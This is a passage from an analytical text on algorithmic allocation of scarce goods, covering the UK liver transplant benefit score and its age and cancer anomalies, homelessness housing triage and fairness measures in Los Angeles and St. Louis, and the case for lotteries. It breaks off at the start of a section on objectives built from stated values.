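The area under each curve up to five years is the number of days the patient can expect to live in that period, so someone certain to survive all five years has an area of 1,826 days. The score is the difference between the two areas.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient used to calculate their score, including age, blood test results and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. The calculation also uses six facts about the donor, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.

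Some patients and some livers are outside this ranking. People with sudden liver failure and several other urgent groups come first. The score applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury, which are about half of the total. When a donor has died because their heart stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. The scheme also directs a random 10% of the livers that reach the main adult list to people with "variant syndromes", such as intractable itching, and ranks these patients by waiting time. This quota helps patients whose illness is hard to live with but may not kill them soon, and who would probably do badly in a ranking by survival.

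### Deaths on the waiting list

The designers simulated who would have received livers under M1 alone, M2 alone and the combined score, using records of past patients that had not been used to build the models. They compared deaths on the list and total years of life, and judged the combined score best. Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplantation did not get worse.

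NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) follows patients for longer. The table covers adults who were not super-urgent cases, grouped by the year they joined the list. "Died" includes people doctors removed from the list because their condition had worsened.

| Joined the list | Died within one year | Received a transplant within one year | Died within two years | Still on the list after two years |
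|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 11% | 65% | 14% | 6% |
| 2015–16 | 10% | 67% | 12% | 5% |
| 2016–17 | 11% | 71% | – | – |
| 2018–19 | 6% | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| 2019–20 | 8% | 70% | 9% | 8% |
| 2020–21 | 12% | 61% | 14% | 8% |
| 2021–22 | 9% | 59% | 11% | 10% |
| 2022–23 | 9% | 60% | 12% | 10% |
| 2023–24 | 8% | 61% | – | – |

Over all the years combined, the share of patients who died within one year fell from 10.9% to 8.6%. The recent figures are fairly impressive because fewer patients die within a year than before the scheme, even though fewer get a transplant in that time. But the two-year death rate has moved back towards its old level, and the share of patients still waiting after two years has roughly doubled.

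It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the score, because the scheme switched from regional to national sharing at the same time as it switched from need to benefit. A national list ranked by need might also have reduced deaths. The simulations compared those two rules directly, but they relied on predictions for patients who received a liver in the simulation and not in reality, so they can't show whether the predictions are right.

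### Why older patients score higher

In November 2023 the Financial Times published an investigation into how the score treats younger patients. It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, she found out only by accident that an algorithm would decide her place. The newsletter accepts that the score saves more lives than the old system did, so it looks for the fault in the score's details.

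Antony Attia, Ben Stutchfield and co-authors examined those details in 2024. They used the records of 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002, along with representative synthetic data, to calculate the score's predictions for each age group. Severity here means the UKELD score, which British doctors use to measure how advanced a liver disease is. All the figures are medians.

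| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's median score was almost twice the younger group's, although the two groups were equally ill by the usual measure. An older patient with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and continental European systems used for comparison did not favour either group.

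Nearly all of the gap comes from M1, because the groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant but by only 26 days with one. So the dispute about accuracy is mainly about whether a 65-year-old on the waiting list would really die so much sooner without a transplant than a 40-year-old with the same UKELD score.

There is some reason to believe it. Age makes many illnesses more dangerous, and the scheme evened out death rates across age groups, which suggests that the old rules had underestimated the risk to older patients. But M1 could also exaggerate a real difference. Patients leave the waiting-list records when they get a transplant, and before 2018 doctors tended to choose the sickest. If doctors acted faster when a younger patient deteriorated, the younger patients who stayed on the list would have been unusually stable, and a model trained on their records would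 overestimate how long young people can wait. The child-welfare hotline has the same problem with children it has already helped. Attia and co-authors warn that biased waiting-list data and short follow-up may limit the accuracy of the predictions.

### The anomaly in liver cancer

An earlier dispute concerned people with liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter to The Lancet by Attia and four colleagues, described medically implausible results for these patients. The scheme has separate models for patients with and without cancer, and models fitted to different groups can contradict each other, for example by implying that the same patient would live longer with a tumour than without one.

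Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. One of the four signatories, Varuna Aluvihare, belonged to the group that oversees the scheme. A medical argument for their position is that younger people with liver cancer often have more stable livers, and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. A low score could then be correct even if it looks wrong. That argument might justify a low priority for some patients with cancer, but it would not justify a model that implied cancer itself was protective.

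NHS Blood and Transplant later adjusted the algorithm to deal with what patient charities call an "unintended consequence" for people with liver cancer. In April 2025 the charities were still asking whether the change had worked. An alternative is to use one model for everybody, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes, so that all patients' benefits are at least on the same scale. (Hepatocellular carcinoma is the most common form of liver cancer.)

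### What five years leaves out

Even with perfect predictions, the agency would have to choose a horizon. In an invented example, a 65-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 10 years with one, while a 35-year-old would live 3 years without one and 30 years with one. The table shows how many years each would gain if the agency counted survival only up to a given horizon.

| Horizon | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 35-year-old |
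|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 10 years | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 15 years | 10 − 1 = 9 | 15 − 3 = 12 |
| No limit | 10 − 1 = 9 | 30 − 3 = 27 |

The older patient comes first at any horizon shorter than 12 years, and the younger one at any longer horizon. With the five-year limit, both patients get the maximum for survival with a transplant, so the benefit score ranks them only by need, meaning how long they would survive without one.

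NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* gives a five-year survival rate of 83% for adults after a planned first transplant. Most recipients therefore outlive the five years that the score counts, so M2, the predicted survival with a transplant, can differ only slightly between someone who will live for six years and someone who will live for thirty. This is why M2 is almost equal in the two age groups.

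According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission by seven patient organisations, the designers used five years because they did not have longer-term data. That was a sensible reason in 2018, but the cutoff had the effect of a value judgement, because it counts a day in the fifth year after a transplant fully and ignores a day in the sixth. An agency that preferred earlier years could instead discount later ones gradually. In the example above, the 65-year-old would come first only if the discount rate were roughly 15% a year or more.

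A longer horizon also has drawbacks. To observe what happens 15 years after a transplant, statisticians have to study operations from at least 15 years ago, and both surgery and patients have changed since then. They could extrapolate from more recent cases, but that would make the ranking depend more heavily on assumptions.

There is also a good argument for treating the 65-year-old first even if the agency counts every year of life. The 35-year-old can wait up to three years, and if another liver arrives in that time, both patients live. Treating the older patient first gains 9 years for certain, plus 27 years multiplied by the younger patient's chance of getting a later liver. Treating the younger patient first gains 27 years, assuming the older one dies before another liver arrives. The older patient should therefore go first if the younger one's chance of a later transplant is above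 two-thirds.

Among all adults who joined the list in 2022–23, 68% received a transplant within two years. That average is too crude to settle whether to extend the horizon, especially for people whom the score keeps near the bottom of the list, but it shows that extending the horizon alone could be a mistake. A score that compares patients for one liver at a time omits the chance that those who miss it will get another. To find the rule that saves the most years, the designers would need to include that chance or simulate the whole waiting list.

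### Whether more life-years is the right aim

The charities accepted that the scheme had reduced deaths, but their main objection in April 2025 was that it measures only whether people are alive. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, had become too ill to work or do much besides sleep: "I wasn't living; I was existing." Others described constant itching, repeated infections and suicidal thoughts. The survival score gives such patients lower priority the longer they are expected to survive in that condition.

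The charities asked NHS Blood and Transplant to include quality of life. The usual method is to multiply each year of life by a number between 0, for a state as bad as death, and 1, for full health. Suppose both patients in the example would live at 0.9 after a transplant, but while waiting the 65-year-old would live at 0.6 and the 35-year-old at 0.3. Over five years, the older patient gains 5 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.6 = 3.9 quality-adjusted years from a transplant, and the younger one gains 5 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.3 = 3.6. Adjusting for quality shrinks the gap from 2 years to 0.3 without changing the five-year horizon.

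Quality weights can put disabled people at a disadvantage. A second 65-year-old might have the same liver disease and life expectancy, but also an unrelated disability that lowers the weights from 0.6 to 0.4 before a transplant and from 0.9 to 0.6 after it. This patient's gain would be 2.6 instead of 3.9, although the transplant adds just as many years. An agency could avoid this by counting only symptoms that a new liver would relieve. But it would still have to decide how many months of itching are as bad as a month of lost life, and whether patients, doctors or the public should make that comparison.

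People also disagree about how age should count. With a long horizon, maximising life-years generally favours the young because they have more years to gain. Some people think the young should have priority because they have had less life so far, a "fair innings" view that is close to leximin applied to whole lifetimes. If a 35-year-old would gain only 2 years and a 65-year-old would gain 9, maximising life-years would mean giving the liver to the older patient, while the fair innings view would favour the younger. Others hold that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim, whatever their age or prospects, which supports ranking by urgency or drawing lots.

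Agencies can also give priority to an age group without deriving it from a benefit formula. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts. Doctors and families had complained that children were waiting five times longer than adults.

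Waiting time is not a factor in most of the liver scheme. The British Liver Trust explains that including it would not serve the goals of need, utility or benefit. That is true, but someone who has waited three years may reasonably think a fair queue matters too.

### A move back towards need

NHS Blood and Transplant commissioned a formal review of the scheme, and its committee circulated draft recommendations in 2025. *NLOS*, a response dated 29 September 2025 from PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, describes many of them. The draft recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It also recommended that the score not use age as an unadjusted variable, that patients be able to appeal against their priority, and that patients and their doctors be able to calculate that priority.

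With a score based on need, no one would have to choose how many years after a transplant to count. The score would still depend on predictions of what happens to people without a transplant. Most of the age gap arose in those predictions, so the recommendation about age matters at least as much as the change of objective. The disadvantage is that a liver could go to a very sick patient who would gain little from it. The rules for joining the list limit that risk, because doctors are supposed to list only people they expect to live at least five years after a transplant.

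Quality of life will be harder to add. The committee acknowledged a shortage of validated tools for measuring it in these patients, and somebody will have to decide how many points to give severe symptoms relative to a higher risk of death.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote both the cancer letter and the 2024 study of age. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant have since been working out how the recommendations would affect the waiting list. PSC Support wants doctors at each centre to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system has proved fair. Its reason is that doctors have used those livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages. It also points out that NHS Blood and Transplant agreed to earlier adjustments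 to the scheme but had still not made them more than five years later.

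## Homelessness services in St. Louis and Los Angeles: fairness measured by outcomes

The review of Britain's liver scheme recommended moving from benefit back towards need. Researchers who study homelessness in the United States have proposed moving from need towards benefit. American communities commonly rank homeless people for housing by vulnerability, and teams in St. Louis and Los Angeles have estimated what would happen if officials also considered how much each kind of housing would help each person. If officials can predict benefit, they can also compare it across groups, which gives fairness a different meaning from the equal error rates that Amsterdam pursued.

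### Ranking people by vulnerability

Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has required the communities it funds to assess homeless people in a standard way and prioritize the most vulnerable. Many adopted the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire from the consulting firm OrgCode. It was meant to replace systems that housed people because they came first, were lucky or had behaved well. This history comes from *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023), the report of a three-year project in which university researchers worked with service providers and people who had been homeless.

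An interviewer asks about topics such as housing history, hospital visits and disabilities, then adds up points for a score from 0 to 17. OrgCode recommended permanent supportive housing (a lasting home with services attached) for people who scored 8 or more, rapid rehousing (a short-term rent subsidy) for those who scored 4 to 7, and only services such as shelter and outreach for everyone else.

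Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, point out that OrgCode did not base these cut-offs on evidence about who benefits from housing or on how many homes there are. In Los Angeles, more than 60% of the people assessed scored high enough for supportive housing, but only about 12% moved into it within two years. The city used to give priority to people with the highest scores. By February 2024, anyone who scored 8 or more could get priority, depending on other factors, according to The Markup (2024).

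The scores themselves were poor. Molly Brown and colleagues found in 2018 that people's scores varied too much from one interview to another. CESTTRR then tested whether the scores predicted harm. Its researchers and an advisory board, most of whose members had been homeless, agreed on which harmful events to look for in the two years after an interview. These included emergency hospital visits, mental health crises, jail bookings and death. The researchers linked county records to 71,747 interviews from 2015 to 2018.

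The researchers measured accuracy by pairing a person who later came to harm with one who did not, and checking which had the higher score. The VI-SPDAT ranked about 54% of such pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also worse at identifying vulnerable people who were Black or Latino than those who were white. To measure this, the researchers converted scores into predicted risks, p, and averaged 1 − p among people who came to harm, so a higher figure means that the tool missed more of their risk. This average was 54% for white people, 5.9 points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latino people.

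The county's records are an imperfect measure of vulnerability. Jail bookings partly reflect policing, so if police arrest Black people more readily, the test exaggerates the scores' bias against Black people. The records may also miss harm to people who avoid public hospitals. But in a 2020 survey of 45 service providers, only 13% thought the questionnaire worked very well for white clients, and only 6% thought so for Black clients. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which coordinates the system, acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" to the Los Angeles Times (2023).

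### A better questionnaire

OrgCode itself told communities in December 2020 to phase out the VI-SPDAT. Some have commissioned replacements, and Central Valley Health Policy Institute's *Racial Equity Analysis* describes the new tool for the Fresno and Madera area of California. In Los Angeles, CESTTRR's researchers reweighted the existing questions. They also adjusted the data to remove the effect of the housing that some people in the records had received, so that the score would reflect a person's risk without help.

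A version designed only for accuracy ranked 64% of pairs correctly. The researchers then adjusted it until the racial gaps in missed risk fell below one point, which reduced the figure to 60% and so lost 4 of the 10 points they had gained. The final questionnaire has 19 questions instead of 35. Only nine were needed for the predictions, but the researchers put others back at the community's request, with little effect on accuracy.

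A model using about 100 facts, many from county health, benefits and justice records, ranked 83% of pairs correctly. It would find vulnerable people much more reliably than any version of the questionnaire. But officials would have to search homeless people's medical and criminal records, and a caseworker could not calculate the score by hand.

Los Angeles now uses the new questionnaire. A notice for staff sessions in April 2026, *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, describes it as the replacement for the VI-SPDAT for adults. In November 2026 a federal judge approved a plan to move control of the area's federal homelessness money from LAHSA, which commissioned the work, to the county, as Gerda (2026) reported in *Judge makes it official*.

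CESTTRR warned that even a good vulnerability score is not enough to decide who should get which service. Some people with high scores may manage with a short-term subsidy, and some with lower scores may need supportive housing. To match people to services, an agency has to predict how each person would do in each one.

### Reassigning places in St. Louis

Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler made such predictions in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019). They used St. Louis area records from 2007 to 2014 that showed the service each household received and whether it asked for help again within two years. The services included emergency shelter, rapid rehousing and transitional housing, which offers up to 24 months' accommodation with intensive support. The researchers estimated each household's chance of returning under each service, using a statistical model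 that adds together many small decision trees. They then reassigned the households to the same number of places to minimise the expected number of returns.

Suppose household A has a 40% chance of returning after transitional housing and a 50% chance after a shelter stay. For household B, the chances are 20% and 45%. If A gets transitional housing and B gets shelter, the expected number of returns is 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85. If they swap, it falls to 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. The swap is an improvement under this objective, but it raises A's risk by 10 percentage points, and A already had the higher risk in either service.

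The researchers found that reassignment could substantially reduce returns across the whole system, but a significant fraction of households would face a higher risk than under the original allocation. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) also notes this drawback in its review of earlier work.

A household does not have grounds for complaint just because it is worse off than under the old system. Household A had no special right to the place a caseworker happened to give it. Its better argument is that its need was greater. An agency that accepts this could give extra weight to high-risk households or cap how much any household's risk can rise, but it would then prevent fewer returns to homelessness.

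The predictions are also uncertain because caseworkers reserved transitional housing for households with greater needs. If caseworkers noticed problems that were missing from the records, the households they sent there would have been harder to help than their records suggested. The model would then underestimate how much transitional housing helps, and the reassignment could move people out of the service that suited them best.

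### Learning an allocation rule in Los Angeles

The St. Louis calculation assigned all the households together, but a real agency has to assign people as they arrive. Tang and colleagues, including Eric Rice and Phebe Vayanos from the CESTTRR project, designed a rule for this situation. It gives each type of housing a deduction, which represents the good that the home could do for somebody else. The rule subtracts this deduction from a person's predicted chance of a good outcome in that housing, and the person joins the queue for the option with the highest result. Each queue is first-come, first-served.

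In the invented example below, each cell shows the predicted chance of staying out of homelessness before and after subtracting 5 points for rapid rehousing, 20 for supportive housing and nothing for services alone.

| Person | Services only | Rapid rehousing | Supportive housing | Queue joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50 | 60, 55 | 80, 60 | Supportive housing |
| B | 60, 60 | 70, 65 | 78, 58 | Rapid rehousing |
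| C | 30, 30 | 33, 28 | 45, 25 | Services only |

Person C has the worst prospects without housing but gets none, because either kind of home is expected to do more good for someone else. The researchers set the prices using past records, so that the number of people joining each queue roughly matches the supply of that kind of home. If supportive housing became more plentiful, its price would fall. C would join the queue for it once the price dropped below 15 points, and B would join once it dropped below 13.

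Tang and colleagues trained the rule on people assessed from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on those assessed in 2018 and 2019. They counted an outcome as good if the person did not return to an emergency shelter, a similar refuge or a street outreach programme within two years.

| Allocation | Good outcomes | Points above the historical allocation |
|---|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% | −5.21 |
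| Historical allocation | 59.46% | – |
| Cut-offs on the VI-SPDAT score, fitted to past data | 59.80% | +0.34 |
| Learned rule | 62.53% | +3.07 |
| Learned rule with equal-access constraint | 62.51% | +3.05 |
| Learned rule with equal-outcome constraint | 62.53% | +3.07 |
| Same method with perfect information | 63.45% | +3.99 |

An extra 3 points may look modest, but it amounts to about 500 more people a year leaving homelessness. Housing improved the success rate by 5.2 points under the historical allocation and by 8.3 points under the learned rule, so the same homes would have done nearly 60% more good. (CESTTRR had published an earlier estimate from this research, of at least 1.9 points.)

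In these data, the most vulnerable people tended to benefit most from housing, so the rule put many of them first. It therefore also passed over people like C less often than one might fear. Prioritizing by need and prioritizing by gain conflicted much more in the Kenyan cash trial.

All these results are simulated, because the researchers had to use models to estimate how people would have fared in homes they did not get. The outcome measure also counts anyone who does not return to the system as a success, including someone who moves to another state or sleeps in a car and never meets an outreach worker. This may be one reason the predicted success rate is 54% even with no housing. If some groups are more likely to lose touch with services, the rule could wrongly count their absence as success.

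CESTTRR presented the approach as a proof of concept, and there is no public sign that Los Angeles has used it to assign homes. The city has so far adopted the part of the research that measures need, but not the part that predicts benefit. Officials elsewhere are also interested in prediction, including in Pittsburgh and rural Missouri, according to Vox's *Homeless people in the US aren’t getting the services they need* (2024).

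### Equal access and equal outcomes

The equal-access constraint in the table required Black, Latino and other minority groups to receive each type of housing at a rate at least as high as white people. The equal-outcome constraint required the share of people with good outcomes to be at least as high in each minority group as among white people, counting everyone, housed or not.

CESTTRR explains that exact equality of access and exact equality of outcomes are generally incompatible. Suppose that two groups have 1,000 people each, and that 60% of the first group and 50% of the second would stay out of homelessness without being given a home. A home raises anyone's chance by 40 percentage points, and there are 200 homes. If each group gets 100 homes, the shares who stay out of homelessness are 64% and 54%. If the second group gets all 200, the first group has no access to the homes, and the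 shares are still unequal, at 60% and 58%.

In Los Angeles, neither constraint lowered the success rate much, partly because neither required much change. The historical allocation already met the outcome constraint, and so did the unconstrained learned rule. That rule gave supportive housing to Black people slightly less often than to white people, so adding the access constraint changed who got housing, but it lowered the success rate by only 0.02 points. The corrected rule met both constraints, which was possible because they allowed minority groups to do better than white people instead of requiring exact equality.

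The outcome constraint also does not rule out a disparity that had worried LAHSA. In 2018 a committee found that Black residents of supportive housing returned to homelessness more often than other residents did. The constraint allows this gap because it compares whole racial groups, and most people in each group never get supportive housing. If landlords or neighbours treat Black tenants worse, the remedy may be to change how the housing is run rather than who gets it.

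The rule meets a constraint by changing the price of housing for some groups. If the price of supportive housing fell from 20 points to 10 for person B's racial group, B would join that queue, while someone of another race with identical predictions would still get rapid rehousing. Openly using race in this way would invite a challenge under American anti-discrimination law, even if the loss in predicted outcomes were small.

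### Comparing benefits between groups

Equal outcomes may be an unreasonable goal for a housing agency if the groups arrive with very different prospects. The agency could instead compare how much it helps each group. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues study several ways to do this, using the St. Louis predictions, in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022). Let u be a household's chance of staying out of homelessness with the service it receives, and let u_min and u_max be its chances with the least and most suitable services. The measures below are averages over each group.

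| Measure | Definition | Better for the group when |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | u − u_min | Higher |
| Regret | u_max − u | Lower |
| Gain | u / u_min | Higher |
| Shortfall | u / u_max | Higher |

(Gain here is a ratio, whereas in the other cases the word has meant the difference that help makes, which is closer to improvement.)

For each household, improvement and regret add up to u_max − u_min, the largest difference that the choice of service can make. In the St. Louis data, this range averaged 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for households with children. Because the averages differ, no allocation can equalise both average improvement and average regret between the two groups.

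Suppose there are 100 households without children and 100 with children, each with the average range. Each household gets either its best service or its worst, and the agency has about 120 of the better places to divide between the two groups. The table gives the results in percentage points, with households without children first.

| Policy | Share getting their best service | Improvement | Regret |
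|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | 60%, 60% | 4.2, 2.4 | 2.8, 1.6 |
| Equal improvement | 43%, 75% | 3.0, 3.0 | 4.0, 1.0 |
| Equal regret | 71%, 50% | 5.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.0 |

Under equal access, households without children do better on improvement and worse on regret than households with children. An advocate for either group could therefore use one of the measures to show that the agency favours the other group. Mashiat and colleagues found a similar conflict in the real allocation in St. Louis, which favoured one of these groups when measured by improvement and the other when measured by regret.

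Measuring gains as ratios instead of differences can cause another conflict. If the worst service gives households without children a 50% chance and those with children a 70% chance, a 3-point improvement is a 6% gain for households without children and about a 4% gain for those with children. The agency would have to decide whether an extra point is worth more to a household with poor prospects, as a concave welfare function assumes.

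Another drawback of equalising improvement is that it sends more of the good places to the households that benefit less from them. In the example, equal access prevents 6.6 returns to homelessness and equal improvement prevents 6. Giving all the households without children their best service, and the remaining 20 places to households with children, would prevent 7.8. Regret has a different weakness. If no available service helps a group much, the group's regret will be low whatever the agency does, and a report on regret would make the group appear to be doing well.

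Even groups with the same average benefits can fare differently. In a simulation, Mashiat and colleagues gave two groups equal average benefits from each service but made the benefits vary more within one group. An allocation that maximised total benefit gave 65% of the more varied group their best service, compared with 46% of the other, because more of its members stood to gain unusually large amounts.

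### When a fairness constraint leaves everyone worse off

A fairness constraint can also harm the group it is supposed to protect. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen showed this in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020), using a standard type of classifier with a limit on how strongly its decisions may be associated with group membership. They treated a favourable decision as a benefit and found that tightening the limit sometimes left both groups with fewer favourable decisions.

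If a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, a rule that halves the permitted gap to 10 points could lead it to approve 45% and 35%, so both groups would get fewer loans. The classifier's objective is to make few errors, and neither that objective nor the constraint rewards approving more people. Always choosing the classifier with the smaller gap therefore violates the Pareto principle, under which a change is bad if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

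An agency that always fills a fixed number of identical places can't lose places in this way. But when it offers several services, an equal-access rule can still leave every group worse off. Suppose 100 disabled single adults would succeed 70% of the time in transitional housing and 50% in rapid rehousing, while 100 families would succeed 60% of the time in transitional housing and 75% in rapid rehousing. With 100 places of each kind, every adult can have transitional housing and every family rapid rehousing, for success rates of 70% and 75%. If both groups must have equal access to each service, half of each group gets the service that works less well for them, and the rates fall to 60% and 67.5%.

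This is a strong reason not to treat a smaller gap as an end in itself, but it does not show that agencies should drop constraints. An official can check from ordinary records whether Black and white applicants get housing at the same rate, but checking whether they benefit equally requires predicting how people would have fared in homes they never lived in. Those predictions may be wrong without anyone noticing for years.

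Constraints can also guard against a flaw in the objective. If discrimination makes it harder for Black tenants to keep a home, a model may correctly predict that housing them will succeed less often, and a rule that maximises success will then give them fewer homes. Most people would consider this unfair even if every prediction were accurate. The access constraint in Los Angeles prevents it with an estimated loss of 0.02 points, which is worth accepting if the estimate is roughly right.

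The form of the constraint also matters, because an agency cannot meet a minimum rate of access for every group by taking homes from the group with more and leaving them empty. Before adopting a constraint, an agency can also compute each group's expected outcomes with and without it, and reject it if it makes them worse for every group. Hu and Chen designed their method to make such comparisons quick.

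### Judging the whole effect on inequality

Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe criticize the usual definitions of fairness more broadly in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). They argue that these definitions allow unequal treatment whenever people differ in "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker is trying to predict. They also argue that the definitions cover only how the algorithm treats people, leaving out the inequality that exists before and after, and that they compare groups but leave out inequality within them.

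A housing rule that maximises success treats a person's likelihood of benefiting from a home as merit, although illness or past discrimination may have reduced that likelihood. In 2022 Black people were about 9% of the population of Los Angeles County but 30% of its homeless people, and a questionnaire with equal error rates across racial groups does not change that disparity. Two racial groups can also have identical access to housing while, within each group, homes go to the people who are easiest to house.

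Kasy and Abebe propose estimating how an algorithm changes the distribution of welfare. In the simplest version, an evaluator would add up w × Δu for everyone affected, where Δu is the algorithm's effect on a person's well-being and w is that person's welfare weight. They also want evaluators to ask who has the power to choose the objective. One way to measure that power is to infer the welfare weights behind the algorithm's decisions, much as economists did for Mexico's PROGRESA.

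This approach would identify cases like the one in which equal access made both groups worse off. It would also distinguish a rule that prevents more returns by moving homes to people who were already doing fairly well from one that does so by helping people in danger. But it requires good estimates of Δu, an alternative to compare the algorithm with, and weights that somebody has to justify. An agency that doubts its estimates could reasonably keep a simple constraint on access as well.

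In the Los Angeles research, people who had been homeless helped define vulnerability for the questionnaire and rewrote many of its questions. For the allocation rule, however, the researchers took from federal policy the goal of preventing returns to homelessness, and decided with staff who match people to housing how to measure it. A person living in a tent might have cared more about safety or a home near family than about staying out of the shelter records for two years.

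### The case for a lottery

Every rule so far gives each person a definite answer. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue that agencies should often leave part of the decision to chance. They start from the idea that people have claims to a scarce good. When there is not enough for everyone, a strict ranking gives no weight to the claim of a person whose claim is slightly weaker. An agency can respect that claim by holding a lottery in which each person's chance reflects the strength of their claim.

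Uncertainty about who needs housing most is another reason to randomise. Given one person who will come to harm and one who will not, the new Los Angeles questionnaire ranks the first higher only 60% of the time, so a one-point difference in score is weak evidence that one person needs a home more than another. Strict rankings can also exclude the same people repeatedly, because a person whom the model underrates will lose out every time the agency runs it, and at any other agency that uses the same model. Wilder and Welle recommended randomising to learn whether a programme works, but these reasons would apply even if an agency already knew.

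A housing lottery can reduce the number of people reached who would otherwise come to harm, depending on whom it includes. Suppose there are 100 homes and 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a 60% predicted risk of serious harm and 800 have a 40% risk. If all the homes go to high-risk people, the agency can expect to reach 60 people who would otherwise come to harm. A lottery among all the applicants would reach about 45 if each person's chance were proportional to their risk, and 44 if everyone's chance were equal. But the 200 high-risk people have the same predicted risk, and there are homes for only half of them, so the agency could choose among them by lottery and still expect to reach 60.

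In Los Angeles, most people scored above the cut-off but few got supportive housing, so the choice among them must have depended on something other than the score. It may have depended on a caseworker's knowledge of the person, which is a good reason to depart from a lottery, or on who had their documents ready or answered the phone.

Tang and colleagues object that an allocation seems neither fair nor easy to interpret when people with the same characteristics receive different resources, so they designed their rule to always place such people in the same queue. But such people still get different treatment, because whoever joined the queue earlier gets a home sooner. Who joins first is often a matter of luck, and the order may favour people who are better at dealing with officials.

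A more serious objection is that a lottery may pass over someone in obvious danger. Few people would accept a draw between a woman who is likely to die on the street this winter and a man who could stay with his brother. Even with proportional chances, the woman could still lose. An agency would have to house the clearest emergencies first and draw lots only among people whose claims are close. The boundaries between these groups would be as disputable as any other cut-off.

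Applicants may also suspect that officials have rigged the draw, or feel that officials who refuse them at random don't care about their circumstances. Public draws that outsiders can check would reduce the suspicion. The feeling of being dismissed is harder to address, but a ranked system has the same problem when it refuses people based on a score that barely predicts anything.

Repeated lotteries can give people a chance of housing that a fixed ranking may not. Someone with a 10% chance each year has a 41% chance of getting a home within five years, whereas someone just below an unchanging cut-off has none. Of the people with that 10% yearly chance, 59% would still be waiting after five years, and shortening the wait for all of them would require more homes, however applicants were chosen.

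## Objectives built from stated values: food donations in Pittsburgh and language models

In Los Angeles, people who had been homeless helped to define vulnerability, but the goal of the housing rule came from federal policy. Public bodies have other ways to bring people's values into an objective. They can adopt a list of principles for every algorithm to respect. They can ask people to make choices and build the objective from the answers, as a food charity in Pittsburgh did. Or they can describe the applicants to a language model and ask it who should come first. (The economists who studied Mexico's PROGRESA worked backwards instead, inferring values from past decisions.)

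### What a list of principles settles

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (FRAIA, 2022) is a 99-page set of questions for government teams considering an algorithm. More than 20 Dutch government organisations had made it their standard for medium- and high-risk algorithms, according to slides published by the Council of Europe (2024). The second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* by Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), is still a tool for discussion and decision-making. The ministry recommends the assessment and is exploring whether to make such an assessment more binding for certain kinds of algorithm, according to a ministry letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications.

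A team using FRAIA has to write down its main objective and any secondary ones, rank them and, where possible, put numbers on them, so that it can later check whether the algorithm achieved them. Cutting employees' workload enough to reduce staff by four full-time posts is a specific enough objective, while "protection of national security" is too vague. The team then lists the public values the algorithm should promote and those it may harm. Suggested examples include equality, solidarity, distributive justice, respect for vulnerable groups and efficient use of resources.

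These questions are useful: if DWP had answered them about its benefit reviews, it would have had to record the money that entitled claimants might lose. But a team can answer them all without deciding how much of one value to give up for another. Under the guidance, the team only has to point out conflicts between values at this stage. It weighs them in a later part on fundamental rights, where it considers whether to use the algorithm at all, but that decision does not determine how to rank applicants.

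Suppose a charity has one carload of food and three pantries that want it. Its principles are to favour pantries that serve poorer areas, are a shorter drive away and have waited longer since their last donation.

| Pantry | Poverty rate in the area | Drive | Weeks since last donation |
|---|---|---|---|
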